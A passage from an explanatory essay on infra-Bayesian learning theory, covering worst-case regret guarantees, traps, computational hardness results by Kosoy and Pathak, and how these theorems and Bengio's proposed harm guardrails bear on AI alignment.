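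Kosoy therefore convincingly answers the charge that she has merely assumed realizability again. But it is still unknown whether a class for the real world would contain hypotheses that are both true and informative, and she has only sketched how to build such a class.

### When the worst case is too low

Even a true and informative hypothesis may guarantee little. One commenter on the theory pointed out that people leave many things to chance and sometimes get lucky, so they don't assume the worst outcome for everything they can't control.

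Defenders reply that an infra-Bayesian agent doesn't assume this either. One of its many hypotheses can put an upper limit on the chance that a person will have a stroke in the next few seconds. The agent learns that this hypothesis holds and plans accordingly. It assumes the worst only about what it has no way of learning.

That is a good answer if the class contains a suitable hypothesis. Suppose the right slot machine pays a coin on 90 per cent of pulls on average, but its chance of paying occasionally drops to 30 per cent without warning, while the left machine's chance is always 40 per cent. If the hypotheses cover only single pulls, the left machine has the higher guaranteed value, and an agent that prefers it loses half a coin per pull on average. If the class also includes the true hypothesis that any thousand pulls of the right machine bring at least 800 coins, the agent can learn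 to use that machine. The usefulness of the guarantee again depends on which hypotheses the designer chooses.

A stranger problem is that the bound applies only to the total. Suppose an agent is guaranteed 390,000 coins from a million pulls and happens to collect 450,000 from the first half. It could earn nothing from the second half and still meet the guarantee. Discussions of infra-Bayesianism use the example of an agent that is pleasantly surprised and then touches a hot stove. One reply is that any agent with a rich prior has to keep exploring, since touching the stove might have some benefit. An agent with a perfect model wouldn't touch the stove, but it also wouldn't have been surprised in the first place.

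The reply shows that ordinary learners also behave oddly, but they still differ from infra-Bayesian ones. An ordinary learner with a good regret bound has to explore less and less often. The luckier an infra-Bayesian has been, the more reward it can throw away, and the loss can be a large share of its total reward. A designer who cares about this would want the guarantee to hold over every long stretch of rounds, not just over the whole run.

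### Traps and running time

The bandit and reinforcement learning results both exclude traps, which are actions that permanently lower what the agent can secure later. In the bandit results, the same hypothesis holds in every round, and in the reinforcement learning result, each episode starts afresh. If misusing a machine could break it permanently, a hypothesis about single pulls could stay true after the break only if it allowed for a payout of zero. The guaranteed value from that machine would then be zero.

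Running time is a more awkward problem for Kosoy, because her case against realizability started from the limits on what an agent can compute. A learning algorithm that no computer could run would have the same fault she finds in Solomonoff induction. Appel and Kosoy state that their reinforcement learning algorithm is not computationally efficient, and they leave open whether one with a comparable bound could run in polynomial time.

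Kosoy and Pathak prove that an efficient algorithm exists when the possible actions form a ball, the possible outcomes form another, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations relating an action to its average outcome. The agent keeps an estimate of which combinations are possible and chooses the action with the best guaranteed value under that estimate. If the results fall outside the estimate, the agent enlarges it.

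In the simpler version of the algorithm, the agent repeats each chosen action for a block of n rounds and averages the outcomes. The average is off by about 1/√n, so over T rounds the agent loses about T/√n in reward. It may also lose as much as n in each of the few blocks that produce surprising averages. With a million rounds, blocks of 10,000 balance the two losses at roughly 10,000 coins each, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The improved version ends a block as soon as the results look wrong, which reduces the loss to the order of √T, or 1,000 coins.

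Kosoy and Pathak require the loss per round to shrink at a definite rate. Otherwise, an agent could put off a calculation of 2¹⁰⁰ steps until it had played 2¹⁰⁰ rounds and still count as efficient.

The problem becomes NP-hard with small changes, such as replacing the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the shape formed by all probability distributions over a finite list of possibilities. With a simplex, even an agent that knows the true hypothesis can't, as far as anyone knows, always find its best action quickly. This is discouraging because such lists are a natural way to describe outcomes. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a problem in which finding the best action is easy once the agent knows the hypothesis, but learning is still hard.

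These results concern the hardest cases, which an agent in the real world may not meet. But they mean that credal sets alone don't make learning feasible. The hypotheses need further structure too. Kosoy made the same point about neural networks and the real world in her interview with Petillo.

Kosoy and Pathak report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working from their notes, improved the bound from order T^(2/3) to order √T. They proved the weaker bound and the hardness results mostly themselves. A single improvement is weak evidence, but it suggests that AI can speed up this kind of research too, which bears on the worry that theory will come too late.

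### What the theorems prove about alignment

The infra-Bayesian regret bounds apply to an agent that knows its reward function but not its environment. In every setting in the table, the agent can calculate its reward from its own action and what it observes. The bounds therefore don't cover the clinic whose reports may be false or the office worker whose orders don't reveal a preference for soup. Appel and Kosoy's example of the household robot includes people as part of an environment that is hard to predict, but the robot doesn't have to work out what they want.

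If the designers chose the wrong reward function, the same theorem would guarantee that the agent pursues that wrong function well. Kosoy and Pathak don't claim otherwise. They think known results in learning theory are probably not enough to solve alignment, and they call their paper a small step towards the efficient learners that a solution may need.

Bengio and colleagues come closer to a theorem about alignment, because they bound the probability of harm itself. But their guardrail needs data that carry information about harm, and they don't yet say how to produce those data.

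Credal sets might supply the partial explanations that Bengio and colleagues are looking for. The delivery robot's guardrail could use the hypothesis that the risk is at most 3 per cent on ordinary streets, where there is plenty of data, and anywhere from zero to 100 per cent on streets the robot has rarely used. This hypothesis is true even though it doesn't describe the steep street. If the guardrail uses the highest probability of harm that the hypothesis allows, it blocks the trip down the steep street and permits the others.

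Neither group has proved a bound of this kind. Appel and Kosoy's prediction market limits the total error over all rounds, which is enough for a good average reward. But a guardrail needs a guarantee about the next action, because one error may cause a disaster.

Such a guardrail would also block every unfamiliar street, even the safe ones, so the robot would never collect the data that could show which are safe. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour, much as Kosoy's agent hands decisions to a person who avoids traps. The guarantee would then depend on an assumption about the mentor's judgment, which the robot couldn't test without taking the risks the guardrail is meant to prevent.
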